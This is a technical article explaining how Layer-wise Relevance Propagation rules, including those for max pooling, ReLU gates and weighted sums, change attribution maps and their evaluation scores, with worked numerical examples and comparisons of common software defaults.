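# How propagation rules for attribution methods affect explanation evaluation scores

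## Attribution maps, relevance propagation and their scores

An attribution map is an array with one number for each pixel of an image. Each number gives that pixel's contribution to a chosen output of a neural network, usually the score for the class the network has picked. People lay the map over the image in colour, as a heatmap, to check what a classifier relies on. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs.

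Many methods produce attribution maps, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Researchers therefore score maps numerically and rank methods by the scores. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a prominent method, complicates the ranking because it is a family of methods. Its user must choose a propagation rule for each kind of layer, and the choice changes both the map and its scores.

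### From pixels to a logit

Most of this work concerns convolutional image classifiers. VGG-16, a standard example, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. According to Samek and colleagues, classifying one image of 224 by 224 pixels with it takes 15.5 billion elementary operations.

A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. It multiplies each value in the patch by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Units at different positions share the same weights, so they detect the same pattern at different places in the image. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. Max-pooling layers, placed after some of the convolutional layers, shrink the array by keeping only the largest activation in each small window, typically two by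 two. Many newer networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations.

At the top, fully connected layers combine the remaining activations into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Explanations usually start from the logit, because a class's probability also changes when another class's logit changes.

### The gradient and Gradient×Input

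In a linear classifier with output $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the contributions add up to the output apart from the bias $b$. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so attribution needs a substitute for $w_i$. The obvious candidate is the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the logit changes as pixel $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient for all pixels in one backward pass.

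On its own, though, the gradient measures sensitivity. In the linear classifier it equals $w_i$ whatever the image shows, so a given pixel gets the same score whether its value is zero or it is bright. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car.

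Gradient×Input fixes this by multiplying the gradient by the input, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which gives $w_i x_i$ in the linear case. Its attributions also sum to the logit in any ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and for functions that scale in this way $\sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$ equals $f(x)$. However, the gradient in deep networks varies erratically between nearly identical inputs, which makes Gradient×Input noisy.

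### The backward pass of LRP

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed distributing the output itself instead of its rate of change. They called the quantity that is passed backward "relevance".

1. Pass the image forward through the network and store every activation.
2. Give the output unit for the chosen class a relevance equal to its logit, and every other output unit a relevance of zero.
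3. Split each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed in the forward pass.
4. For each unit in the lower layer, add up the shares that arrive from above. The total is that unit's relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. Steps 3 and 4 then fit into one formula:

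$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

The fraction is unit $i$'s share of the total input to unit $j$, and the outer sum adds up unit $i$'s shares from all the units it feeds.

As an example, a toy network has two input pixels with values 2 and 1, two hidden ReLU units A and B, and no biases. A has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 3. B has weights 2 and −3, so its activation is 4 − 3 = 1. The logit is twice A's activation plus B's, or 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Going backward, A receives 6 of the 7 and B receives 1. A's weighted inputs were 2 and 1, so it passes 4 to the first pixel and 2 to the second. B's were 4 and −3, so it passes 4 to the first pixel and −3 to the second. The resulting map is (8, −1), which sums to the logit.

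The pixel relevances sum to $f(x)$ because each layer passes on as much relevance as it receives. The fractions for each unit $j$ add up to 1, so the unit passes on exactly $R_j$. Summing over the layer gives $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$, and this equality holds at every layer from the output down to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where current balances at every node and therefore overall.

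If the denominator includes the bias $b_j$, as in Bach and colleagues' version for neural networks, the inputs of unit $j$ receive the fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of its relevance, where $z_j$ is the full sum with the bias. The bias absorbs the rest, or adds relevance if its sign is opposite to that of $z_j$. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treated each bias as an additional input and followed the relevance through VGG-16 on 200 photographs. The biases received 92% of the logit on average under the general formula and 16% under a rule that follows only positive contributions. Both rules conserved the logit almost to the last digit, so a rule can conserve relevance even when its pixel map sums to only a small part of the logit.

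The general formula is called LRP-0 when it is applied unchanged at every weighted sum. In the toy network the gradient is (4, −1), so Gradient×Input gives (8, −1), the same map as LRP-0. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, provided each max-pooling unit sends all its relevance to its largest input. On such networks, LRP can differ from Gradient×Input only if its rules depart from the general formula.

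Those departures are easy to implement. Montavon and colleagues implement a layer's backward step in four operations. They run a forward pass with edited weights, divide the incoming relevance by the result, run a backward pass through the same weights, and multiply by the activations. Switching between many of the rules means changing how the code edits the weights.

### What the formula leaves open

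Conservation is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of conditions, and they accept that algorithms with different results can satisfy them. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The relevances sum to the output, as conservation requires, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no part of the image can count against the predicted class.

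Propagation rules can differ in how they handle cancellation between positive and negative contributions. In the toy network, unit B received a relevance of 1 and sent out 4 and −3. If its weight of −3 changes to −3.9, its activation drops to 0.1. It then receives a relevance of 0.1 and sends out 4 and −3.9, each about forty times the size of the relevance it received. This ratio has no upper limit as the denominator approaches zero. Adding a small constant ε to the denominator limits the ratio but absorbs some relevance. Another option is to treat positive and negative contributions separately and choose how much weight to give each.

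That choice can change the sign of a pixel's relevance. With the original weights, if the rule distributes B's relevance among positive contributions only, the first pixel gets 4 + 1 = 5 and the second gets 2 + 0 = 2. The new map (5, 2) still sums to 7, as (8, −1) did, but the second pixel now counts for the class instead of against it.

One way to check the two maps is to set each pixel to zero in turn and measure the change in the logit. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the logit from 7 to 2, a drop of 5, which is what the positive-only rule assigned to it. Setting the second pixel to zero raises the logit from 7 to 8, which agrees with the −1 that LRP-0 assigned. Each rule matches the removal effect for only one pixel. The two effects, 5 and −1, add up to 4 rather than 7, so no map that conserves the logit could have matched both.

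Max pooling needs its own rule because a maximum is not a sum, so it has no terms $z_{ij}$ to take proportions of. If a window holds the activations 5 and 4, the output is 5, but without the 5 it would still have been 4. One could therefore credit the 5 with everything or give the 4 a share. Bach and colleagues treat the maximum as a limiting case of a generalised mean, which sends all relevance to the largest activation, whereas Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing it in proportion to the activations. Normalisation layers and smooth activation functions also need separate decisions.

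In practice, people mix rules within one network. Samek and colleagues illustrate LRP with the ε rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-only rule in the convolutional ones. *HiLRP* (2026) adapts LRP to a newer architecture, the vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another through attention, and specifies separate rules for three classes of module. It also warns that if the intended rule is not applied to a certain kind of normalisation layer, the relevance for each patch is forced to sum to zero and the software raises no error. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that the rule for each layer is a design choice that needs to be justified. That seems correct, and it means that a results table listing only "LRP" does not fully describe the method used.

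### Scoring a map

Nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel in a photograph, so evaluation scores measure properties that a good map should have. Five families of scores are relevant here.

- Localisation scores measure how much of the map falls on the annotated object.
- Robustness scores measure how little the map changes under a slight perturbation of the input.
- Complexity scores measure how few pixels carry most of the map.
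- Faithfulness scores measure whether altering the highest-ranked pixels changes the network's output most.
- Randomisation scores measure how much the map changes when the tester scrambles the network's weights or asks about a different class.

None of these is the same as correctness. A map that ignored the network and marked the same pixels every time would be perfectly robust. A map with a single bright pixel would score very well on complexity. Localisation presupposes that the network uses the object, so an accurate map of the horse classifier above would highlight the copyright tag and score badly. One can also compute localisation and complexity from a finished map (plus an annotation, for localisation) without running the network again. This takes little compute, but it cannot show whether the map has anything to do with the model.

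Many studies compute their scores with a shared library. Hedström and colleagues built *Quantus*, an open-source Python toolkit, because no existing tool evaluated explanations thoroughly. Its first release grouped metrics into the five families above and a sixth, axiomatic metrics, which test formal properties such as whether a map's values add up to the model's output. According to its later package page, Quantus has more than 35 metrics and built-in support for several libraries that generate the maps. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability for models that combine several kinds of input, also adopts the six categories.

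The terminology is less standardized than the software. Some papers write "stability" for robustness, and Montavon and colleagues use "continuity" for much the same idea and "selectivity" for a form of faithfulness. There are more than 35 metrics in six categories, and those in the same category can use different formulas, so two papers can both report "robustness" and have measured different quantities.

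### Three meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" causes particular trouble, because papers on attribution use it for three unrelated things.

Sometimes "baseline" means a competing method, such as Gradient×Input, that a new method is supposed to beat. This is the term's usual meaning in machine learning.

It can also mean a replacement value, the number substituted for a removed pixel in a faithfulness test. Zero, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image are all common, and the choice affects the result. In the toy network, setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the logit by 5, but setting it to 1 lowers the logit by only 3. The Quantus documentation uses the replacement value to illustrate how a single parameter can affect the ranking of methods. Some attribution methods need a similar reference input to compute the map, and Sarpong and Commey caution that zero is often a poor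 choice for images because black pixels are themselves features.

In the remaining sense, a baseline is an uninformative map, made without using the model's reasoning, that researchers score as a control. Examples are random noise and the image itself. Gibaru and Nyiri included a random map in their VGG-16 experiments. On 200 photographs of cats and dogs, LRP-0 placed 73.6% of its absolute relevance inside the animal, compared with 57.7% for the random map. Random noise spreads evenly, so its score mostly reflects how much of the picture the animal fills. On their faithfulness score, the random map got −0.001, LRP-0 got 0.053 and the positive-only rule got 0.431. Zero is a sensible reference point for that score, but a localisation score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a random map's score on the same photographs.

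## How relevance passes back through max pooling

On the backward pass, the output of each max-pooling window receives some relevance, and the propagation rule divides it among the positions in the window. For example, a two-by-two window with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1) has an output of 4, which might receive a relevance of 10.

As in the toy network, removal effects do not determine how to divide the relevance. They add up to only 1 here, because the output would still be 3 without the 4. In reading order, the winner-take-all rule gives the four positions (10, 0, 0, 0), the proportional rule gives (4, 3, 2, 1), and the equal-share rule gives 2.5 to each. All three results sum to 10, so conservation cannot be used to choose between them.

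### Winner-take-all

Write $x_i$ for the activation at position $i$ of the window and $R$ for the relevance that the window's output received. The winner-take-all rule is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } x_i \text{ is the largest activation in the window} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bach and colleagues used this winner-take-all rule in the original LRP paper. It follows the forward pass closely, because only the largest activation reached the next layer. It also needs no extra code, because the derivative of a maximum is 1 with respect to the largest input and 0 with respect to the others, so ordinary backpropagation already passes the whole gradient to the largest input. For the same reason, winner-take-all is the pooling rule under which LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines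 Really Learn*, applied it to the neural network that they compared with the copyright-tag horse classifier.

The rule passes all of a window's relevance to the largest value, however close the others are. In a window whose two largest values are 4 and 3.99, the 3.99 gets nothing, although a tiny change in the image could make it the largest and move all the relevance to it. If the windows are two by two and do not overlap, the rule also gives zero relevance to at least three quarters of the units directly below the pooling layer. The developers of innsight, an R package for explaining neural networks, added an alternative because they considered the number of zero relevances too high.

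### Proportional sharing

The proportional rule divides the relevance according to the activations:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}} \, R$$

Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing relevance among the pooled inputs according to their activations, for a family of pooling layers that ranges from sum pooling to max pooling. They choose this rule for continuity, because the shares change gradually as the activations change.

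The formula is LRP-0 with every weight equal to 1 for sum pooling, but it is more of a convention for max pooling. In the example, it assigns 6 of the 10 units of relevance to activations that had no effect on the output. Montavon and colleagues advise people who train their own networks to prefer sum or average pooling to max pooling, though this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. Their reason is that LRP with sum or average pooling fits better with deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives propagation rules from a Taylor expansion at each layer.

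The formula also assumes that no activation is negative. This holds if the pooling layer comes after a ReLU, but some networks pool before the ReLU. In a window containing 4, −3, 0 and 0, the activations sum to 1, so the formula splits a relevance of 10 into 40 for the first activation and −30 for the second.

Winner-take-all and proportional sharing are both special cases of one formula:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i^p}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}^p} \, R$$

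The formula is the proportional rule when $p = 1$ and approaches winner-take-all as $p$ grows. It gives equal shares when $p = 0$ and the activations are positive. Gradient×Input yields this formula for a layer that computes a generalised mean, $\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$, where $N$ is the number of positions. This mean approaches the maximum as $p$ grows, so Bach and colleagues' limiting argument leads to winner-take-all. Montavon and colleagues instead keep $p = 1$ for every layer in the family.

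Intermediate values of $p$ are also possible. With $p = 2$, the example window gets about (5.3, 3.0, 1.3, 0.3). One principled way to choose $p$ is to compare the result with the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the average amount each activation raises the maximum when the four are added to an empty window in every possible order. Scaled to a total of 10, the Shapley values are about (5.2, 2.7, 1.5, 0.6), close to the result for $p = 2$. By that standard, winner-take-all gives the largest activation too much relevance and proportional sharing gives it too little.

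*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) uses a different intermediate rule for a layer that computes a soft minimum. Each input's share of the relevance is proportional to $\exp(-\gamma x_i)$, where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the layer favours the smallest input. With the sign reversed to suit a maximum, and $\gamma = 1$, the example window would get about (6.4, 2.4, 0.9, 0.3). The rule follows from the function that the soft-minimum layer computes, but a hard maximum has no $\gamma$, so a user who borrowed the rule would have to pick a value.

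### Equal sharing and the flat rule

The equal-share rule ignores the activations altogether:

$$R_i = \frac{R}{N}$$

innsight offers this alternative. It removes the zeros but also gives relevance to inactive units. If the window held 4, 0, 0 and 0, the three inactive units would still receive 2.5 each.

Equal sharing seems a poor match for LRP-0 in the layer below, because it can lead to relevance with the wrong sign. Suppose an inactive unit had two weighted inputs, 2 and −3. Their sum is −1, which the ReLU turned into zero. If the software passes relevance through the ReLU unchanged, LRP-0 divides the unit's relevance of 2.5 by −1. The first input gets $2/(-1) \times 2.5 = -5$ and the second gets $(-3)/(-1) \times 2.5 = 7.5$. The input that pushed the unit towards activation therefore counts against the class, and the input that suppressed the unit counts for it. A rule that follows only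 positive contributions avoids this reversal and sends the whole 2.5 to the first input.

LRP has a similar rule for weighted sums, the flat rule, which treats all inputs of a unit as contributing equally. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the rule is meant to carry the relevance of higher units down to the input through their receptive fields, the patches of the image that those units respond to, without further transformation. People mostly use it in the first layer or first few layers. It does not suit fully connected layers, where it would give every input the same relevance.

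At a pooling layer, the flat rule and the equal-share rule are identical. Kohlbrenner and colleagues extended the flat rule through all the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16 and got a very coarse map. They compare it to class activation mapping, which computes a small map near the top of the network and enlarges it to the size of the image. Without the flat rule, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted the fur pattern, whereas with the flat rule in all these layers, it highlighted the general region of the cat.

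In the lower layers that use the flat rule, the formula makes the spread of relevance independent of both weights and activations, so these layers apply the same blur to every image. The resulting map can still show where the evidence is, because the upper layers determine the relevance before the blur, but it cannot show which details within that region mattered.

### Two pooling layers in a row

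The differences between the rules grow with depth. If each of the four activations in the example is the output of a lower two-by-two window, with no convolution in between, the relevance of 10 spreads over 16 positions.

| Activations in the lower window | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Equal-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 each |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 each | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 each |
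| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 each | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 each |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 each | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.625 each |

Winner-take-all leaves 15 zeros, and the largest value is still 10. Under proportional sharing the largest value falls to 2, and the only zeros are at the four positions with no activation. Equal sharing gives every position the same relevance. Under proportional sharing, a unit's relevance also depends on its neighbours. The 1 in the last window gets as much relevance as the 2 in the first because it is the only nonzero activation in its window.

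After $n$ such layers, winner-take-all has put all the relevance on one position out of $4^n$, while equal sharing has given each position $1/4^n$ of the total. In VGG-16, which has five pooling layers, $4^n$ is 1,024. Real maps are less extreme because the convolutional layers between the pooling layers spread each unit's relevance over a patch of the layer below. This fills in some of the gaps that winner-take-all leaves and blurs the other maps further.

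### Two ways to treat a maximum as an average

Descriptions of these rules sometimes say that the backward pass treats max pooling as average pooling, which can mean two different things. In innsight, it means that every input gets an equal share of the relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues derive LRP's rule for an actual average-pooling layer and get shares in proportion to the activations. They model the relevance of the layer's output as the output times a constant $c$, and expand this around the point where all inputs are zero. Input $i$ then receives $c\,x_i/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. Since the relevance of the output is $c \sum_i x_i/N$, the input's share is $x_i/\sum_{i'} x_{i'}$, as in the proportional rule. Larger inputs get larger shares because they contribute more to the average, even though all inputs have the same weight.

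Much of the confusion comes from whether the code passes back relevance or a gradient. For a method like Gradient×Input, the relevance of a unit is its activation times its gradient. In the example, the output has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 10, so its gradient is 2.5. Average pooling would divide this gradient equally, giving 0.625 to each position. Multiplying by the activations gives relevances of (2.5, 1.875, 1.25, 0.625). Dividing the gradient equally therefore divides the relevance in proportion to the activations, but the relevances add up to only 6.25 instead of 10, because the average of the window is smaller than its maximum.

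The same distinction affects a method that uses the proportional rule outside LRP. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) introduced Rectified Gradient, which lets a gradient through a ReLU unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. This hard threshold tends to make the maps look rough, so they replaced the usual backward step at max-pooling layers with the proportional rule to smooth them.

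1. Compute the average of the window and add $10^{-10}$ to avoid division by zero. In the example the average is 2.5.
2. Divide the incoming quantity by this average. An incoming 10 becomes 4.
3. Send the result back through average pooling, which gives each position a quarter of it, here 1.
4. Multiply by the activations, which gives (4, 3, 2, 1).

This would be exactly the proportional rule if it were applied to relevance, but Rectified Gradient applies it to gradients. An incoming gradient of 2.5 becomes (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25), and multiplying by the activations gives relevances of (4, 2.25, 1, 0.25). These are proportional to the squares of the activations and add up to 7.5 instead of 10. Rectified Gradient is not designed to conserve relevance, so this is not an error, but "proportional redistribution" has a different meaning here than in LRP.

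Kim and colleagues also tested the modified method on a case where part of the right answer is known. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random noise. They trained a network on these images and added up the absolute attribution inside the patch. Since the patch cannot help with classification, a good map should give it almost no attribution. Rectified Gradient with proportional sharing gave the patch the least attribution of all the methods they compared. Without proportional sharing, it performed about as well as DeepLIFT, a method described below.

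This is modest evidence for the rule. Sharing gradients proportionally can shrink the total attribution at each of the network's two max-pooling layers, as the fall from 10 to 7.5 illustrates. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps to a common total before summing, this shrinkage could account for some of the improvement.

### When the whole window is zero

In a window of zeros, the proportional formula becomes zero divided by zero. The small constant in Kim and colleagues' code prevents an error, but the last step multiplies by activations of zero, so the window passes no relevance back and conservation fails. Equal sharing conserves the total by splitting it among four inactive units. Winner-take-all implemented through the gradient also conserves the total, but sends all of it to whichever of the four tied positions the software recorded as the maximum.

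The problem never arises with most rules. A window of zeros has an output of zero, which contributes nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer. LRP-0, the ε rule and the positive-only rule share relevance according to contributions, so they send none to such a window. The flat rule and the $w^2$ rule, which shares relevance according to the squared weights, do send some.

This should affect one of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' variants, which uses the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers of VGG-16. The network's first pooling layer lies between the second and third of these, so relevance from the third layer reaches windows of zeros. How it passes through them depends on the pooling rule and possibly on how the software breaks ties. The effect on the final map is probably small, because the two remaining flat layers blur the result before it reaches the pixels.

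### DeepLIFT's rule

DeepLIFT avoids some of these difficulties by running the network on both the image and a reference input, such as a black image, and distributing the difference between the two outputs. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, implements DeepLIFT with a special rule for max pooling.

Let $m$ be the window's maximum on the image and $m'$ its maximum on the reference. If $m$ is larger, the code assigns the difference $m - m'$ to the position of the maximum on the image. If $m'$ is larger, the difference is negative, and the code assigns it to the position of the maximum on the reference. Suppose the reference activations in the example window are (1, 3, 0, 0). The output rises from 3 to 4, and the top left position gets the whole difference of 1. If the reference activations are instead (1, 6, 0, 0), the output falls from 6 to 4, and the top right position gets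 −2 because its drop from 6 to 3 lowered the maximum.

The code passes back a multiplier, which is the assigned difference divided by the change in that position's activation. In the two cases, the multiplier is 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. It cannot exceed 1 because the winning position's activation changes at least as much as the output does. When $m$ is larger, that activation rises from at most $m'$ to $m$, and the same argument applies in reverse when $m'$ is larger. If the change in activation is close to zero, the code uses the ordinary gradient instead.

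The rule conserves the difference from the reference. When all the activations in a window are zero, it still determines which position receives the relevance, unless the reference activations are all zero too. But it is still winner-take-all, since a single position receives all the relevance. If all the reference activations in the window are zero, the relevance goes to the same position as under the LRP rule. The rule also makes the map depend on the choice of reference.

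### Defaults in common software

Most users never choose a pooling rule, because their software has a default. Zennit, a PyTorch library, assigns a rule to each type of layer through ready-made sets called composites. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, any layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient, and for max pooling this winner-take-all behaviour is the intended one for LRP. The composites therefore have no entry for max pooling. For average pooling, the LRP composites use a rule that shares relevance in proportion to each input's fraction of the output. Two networks that differ only in their type of pooling thus get different backward rules under the same composite. Users can override this by adding their own entries, which take precedence over the built-in ones.

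In innsight the default is also winner-take-all, and changing one argument switches to equal sharing.

Captum's implementation of LRP assigns the ε rule to max-pooling layers, as it does to convolutional and fully connected ones. The rule works even though max-pooling layers have no weights, because Captum computes relevance by modifying PyTorch's gradients. In gradient form, the ε rule multiplies each input by its gradient and by $R/(x_{\max} + \varepsilon)$, where $x_{\max}$ is the output of the window. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the winning input, which receives $R\,x_{\max}/(x_{\max} + \varepsilon)$, so the result is winner-take-all with a tiny loss. In the example, an ε of 0.01 would leave the winner with 9.975. In a window of zeros the same formula gives zero, so Captum would drop relevance that Zennit keeps. Captum can also report the difference between the network's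 output and the sum of the map, so users can check how much relevance was lost overall.

All three libraries therefore default to winner-take-all or something very close to it. Montavon and colleagues recommend a different rule, so someone who cites their tutorial and runs LRP with default settings will probably not be using their pooling rule.

Published papers do not always specify which pooling rule was used. Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed their VGG-16 maps with the iNNvestigate library and their maps for a second network with the LRP Toolbox. They describe the rules for convolutional and fully connected layers in detail but mention pooling layers only for the variant that extends the flat rule to them. To repeat the other experiments exactly, a reader would have to look up the pooling rule in the code of both libraries, in the versions the researchers used.

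## How rules treat ReLU units, normalisation and smooth activations

Outside the pooling layers, the rules differ mainly in how much relevance they give to inputs that increase a unit's weighted sum and to inputs that decrease it. In LRP, the ReLU after the sum requires no choice of rule, because the relevance of its output becomes the relevance of its input. Normalisation layers and activation functions with negative outputs are harder to handle, because several of the rules only work as intended when no activation is negative.

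### Five rules for a weighted sum

As before, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$. The sum of the contributions to unit $j$ is $z_j$. The positive part of $z_{ij}$ is $z_{ij}^+$ (zero if $z_{ij}$ is negative), and its negative part is $z_{ij}^-$. The bias can count as one more contribution.

LRP-0 is the general formula, and LRP-ε adds a small constant to its denominator:

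$$\text{LRP-0:}\quad R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j \qquad\qquad \text{LRP-ε:}\quad R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The sign function ensures that ε moves the denominator away from zero. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives the rule without the sign function. The omission makes no difference for an active ReLU unit, whose sum is positive. If the sum is slightly negative, however, a positive ε can bring the denominator closer to zero.

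LRP-z+ uses only the positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

LRP-αβ distributes relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write it as

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

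The usual settings are α2β1 (α = 2, β = 1) and α1β0, which is the same as z+. Excitation Backprop also uses the z+ formula. Gibaru and Nyiri put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their weights of 2 and −1 correspond to α2β1 in other papers.

LRP-γ, which the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives as an example, keeps all the contributions but increases the positive weights:

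$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j$$

With γ = 0 this rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z+. The formula favours positive contributions only if the inputs are not negative, because a positive weight on a negative input makes a negative contribution.

Suppose a unit has contributions of +6, +3 and −5, so its activation is 4, and it receives a relevance of 4. The table shows what each rule passes back in this case and when the last contribution is −8.9, which lowers the activation to 0.1. The relevance stays at 4 to isolate the effect of the rule, although a nearly inactive unit would usually receive less.

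| Rule | Contributions +6, +3, −5 | Contributions +6, +3, −8.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6, 3, −5 | 240, 120, −356 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 4.8, 2.4, −4 | 21.8, 10.9, −32.4 |
| LRP-z+ | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 2.67, 1.33, 0 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 5.33, 2.67, −4 | 5.33, 2.67, −4 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 12.8, 6.4, −15.1 |

All the rules except LRP-ε conserve the relevance of 4. LRP-ε passes on 3.2 in the first case and less than 0.4 in the second. An ε of 1 is unusually large. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tests attribution maps on questions about computer-generated scenes, used 0.001. With an ε that small, LRP-ε is practically the same as LRP-0 except for units whose contributions almost cancel.

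LRP-γ limits the effect of cancellation without losing relevance. If a unit has no bias, the absolute relevance it passes back sums to at most $1 + 2/\gamma$ times the absolute relevance it received, which is 9 times for γ = 0.25. With z+, the factor is always 1.

Under α2β1, if a unit has contributions of both signs, the relevance it passes on always totals three times what it receives in absolute value. If it receives 4, the positive inputs get 8 in total and the negative ones −4, however strong or weak their contributions were. With contributions of +9 and −0.01, the negative one would still get −4. If there were no negative contribution, its term in the formula would be zero divided by zero. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that implementations drop this term, so the unit receives 4 but passes on 8, and conservation fails. Their own version, LRPN, switches to z+ at such units and has a counterpart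 for units with only negative contributions.

The factor of 3 may explain an earlier report by Montavon and colleagues that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If each layer can triple the absolute relevance, values of opposite sign can grow larger in a network with more layers.

z+ also has a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition, which Samek and colleagues outline. It starts by asking how far one would have to turn down the positively contributing inputs, all by the same fraction, to make the unit inactive. In the example the positive contributions add up to 9 and must fall to 5, so the fraction is 4/9. The inputs lose 6 × 4/9 = 2.67 and 3 × 4/9 = 1.33, which are exactly their z+ relevances. The derivation leaves the −5 as it is, so that input gets nothing. This gives z+ a clear meaning for a single unit. To repeat the step in the layer below,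 however, one has to assume that a unit's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor, which is only an approximation.

### Gates at the ReLU

Methods that pass back a gradient have to decide what to do at the ReLU itself. Let $z$ be the input of the ReLU and $g$ the gradient that arrives from above, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. Three well-known methods pass on:

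$$\text{plain gradient: } g\,[z > 0] \qquad \text{DeconvNet: } g\,[g > 0] \qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } g\,[z > 0]\,[g > 0]$$

The plain gradient is blocked at inactive ReLU units. DeconvNet instead blocks negative gradients and lets positive ones through even at inactive units. Guided Backpropagation blocks a gradient if it is negative or the unit is inactive. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation remove negative gradients to show only the evidence for the class, but they do so only at the ReLU units. In the toy network, both hidden units are active and receive positive gradients, so all three methods give (4, −1). The negative weight of −3 still affects the result, whereas z+ would have dropped it.

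LRP also has a gate of this kind, although it is hidden in the formula. Write a unit's relevance as its activation times a factor $c$, which plays the role of the gradient. For LRP-γ, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows that the factor passes backward as

$$c_i = \sum_j (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+) \, \frac{\max(0, z_j)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} \, c_j$$

The fraction replaces the ReLU's gate of 0 or 1. For the example unit with γ = 0.25, it is 4/6.25 = 0.64. The gate is 4/9, or about 0.44, for z+ and 1 for LRP-0. When the activation falls to 0.1, the gate falls to 0.04 for LRP-γ and 0.01 for z+ but stays at 1 for LRP-0. A unit that is about to switch off has therefore lost most of its influence on a z+ map, but it keeps its full influence on an LRP-0 map until it switches off. This is why Gibaru and Nyiri can prove that LRP-0 maps may jump where a unit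 switches off.

### Composites

Composites assign different rules to different layers, usually because LRP-ε, like Gradient×Input, becomes noisy in deep networks when every layer uses it. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing neural networks, therefore uses the ε rule in the fully connected layers at the top and an αβ rule with β = 1 in the convolutional layers, so that negative contributions are still included.

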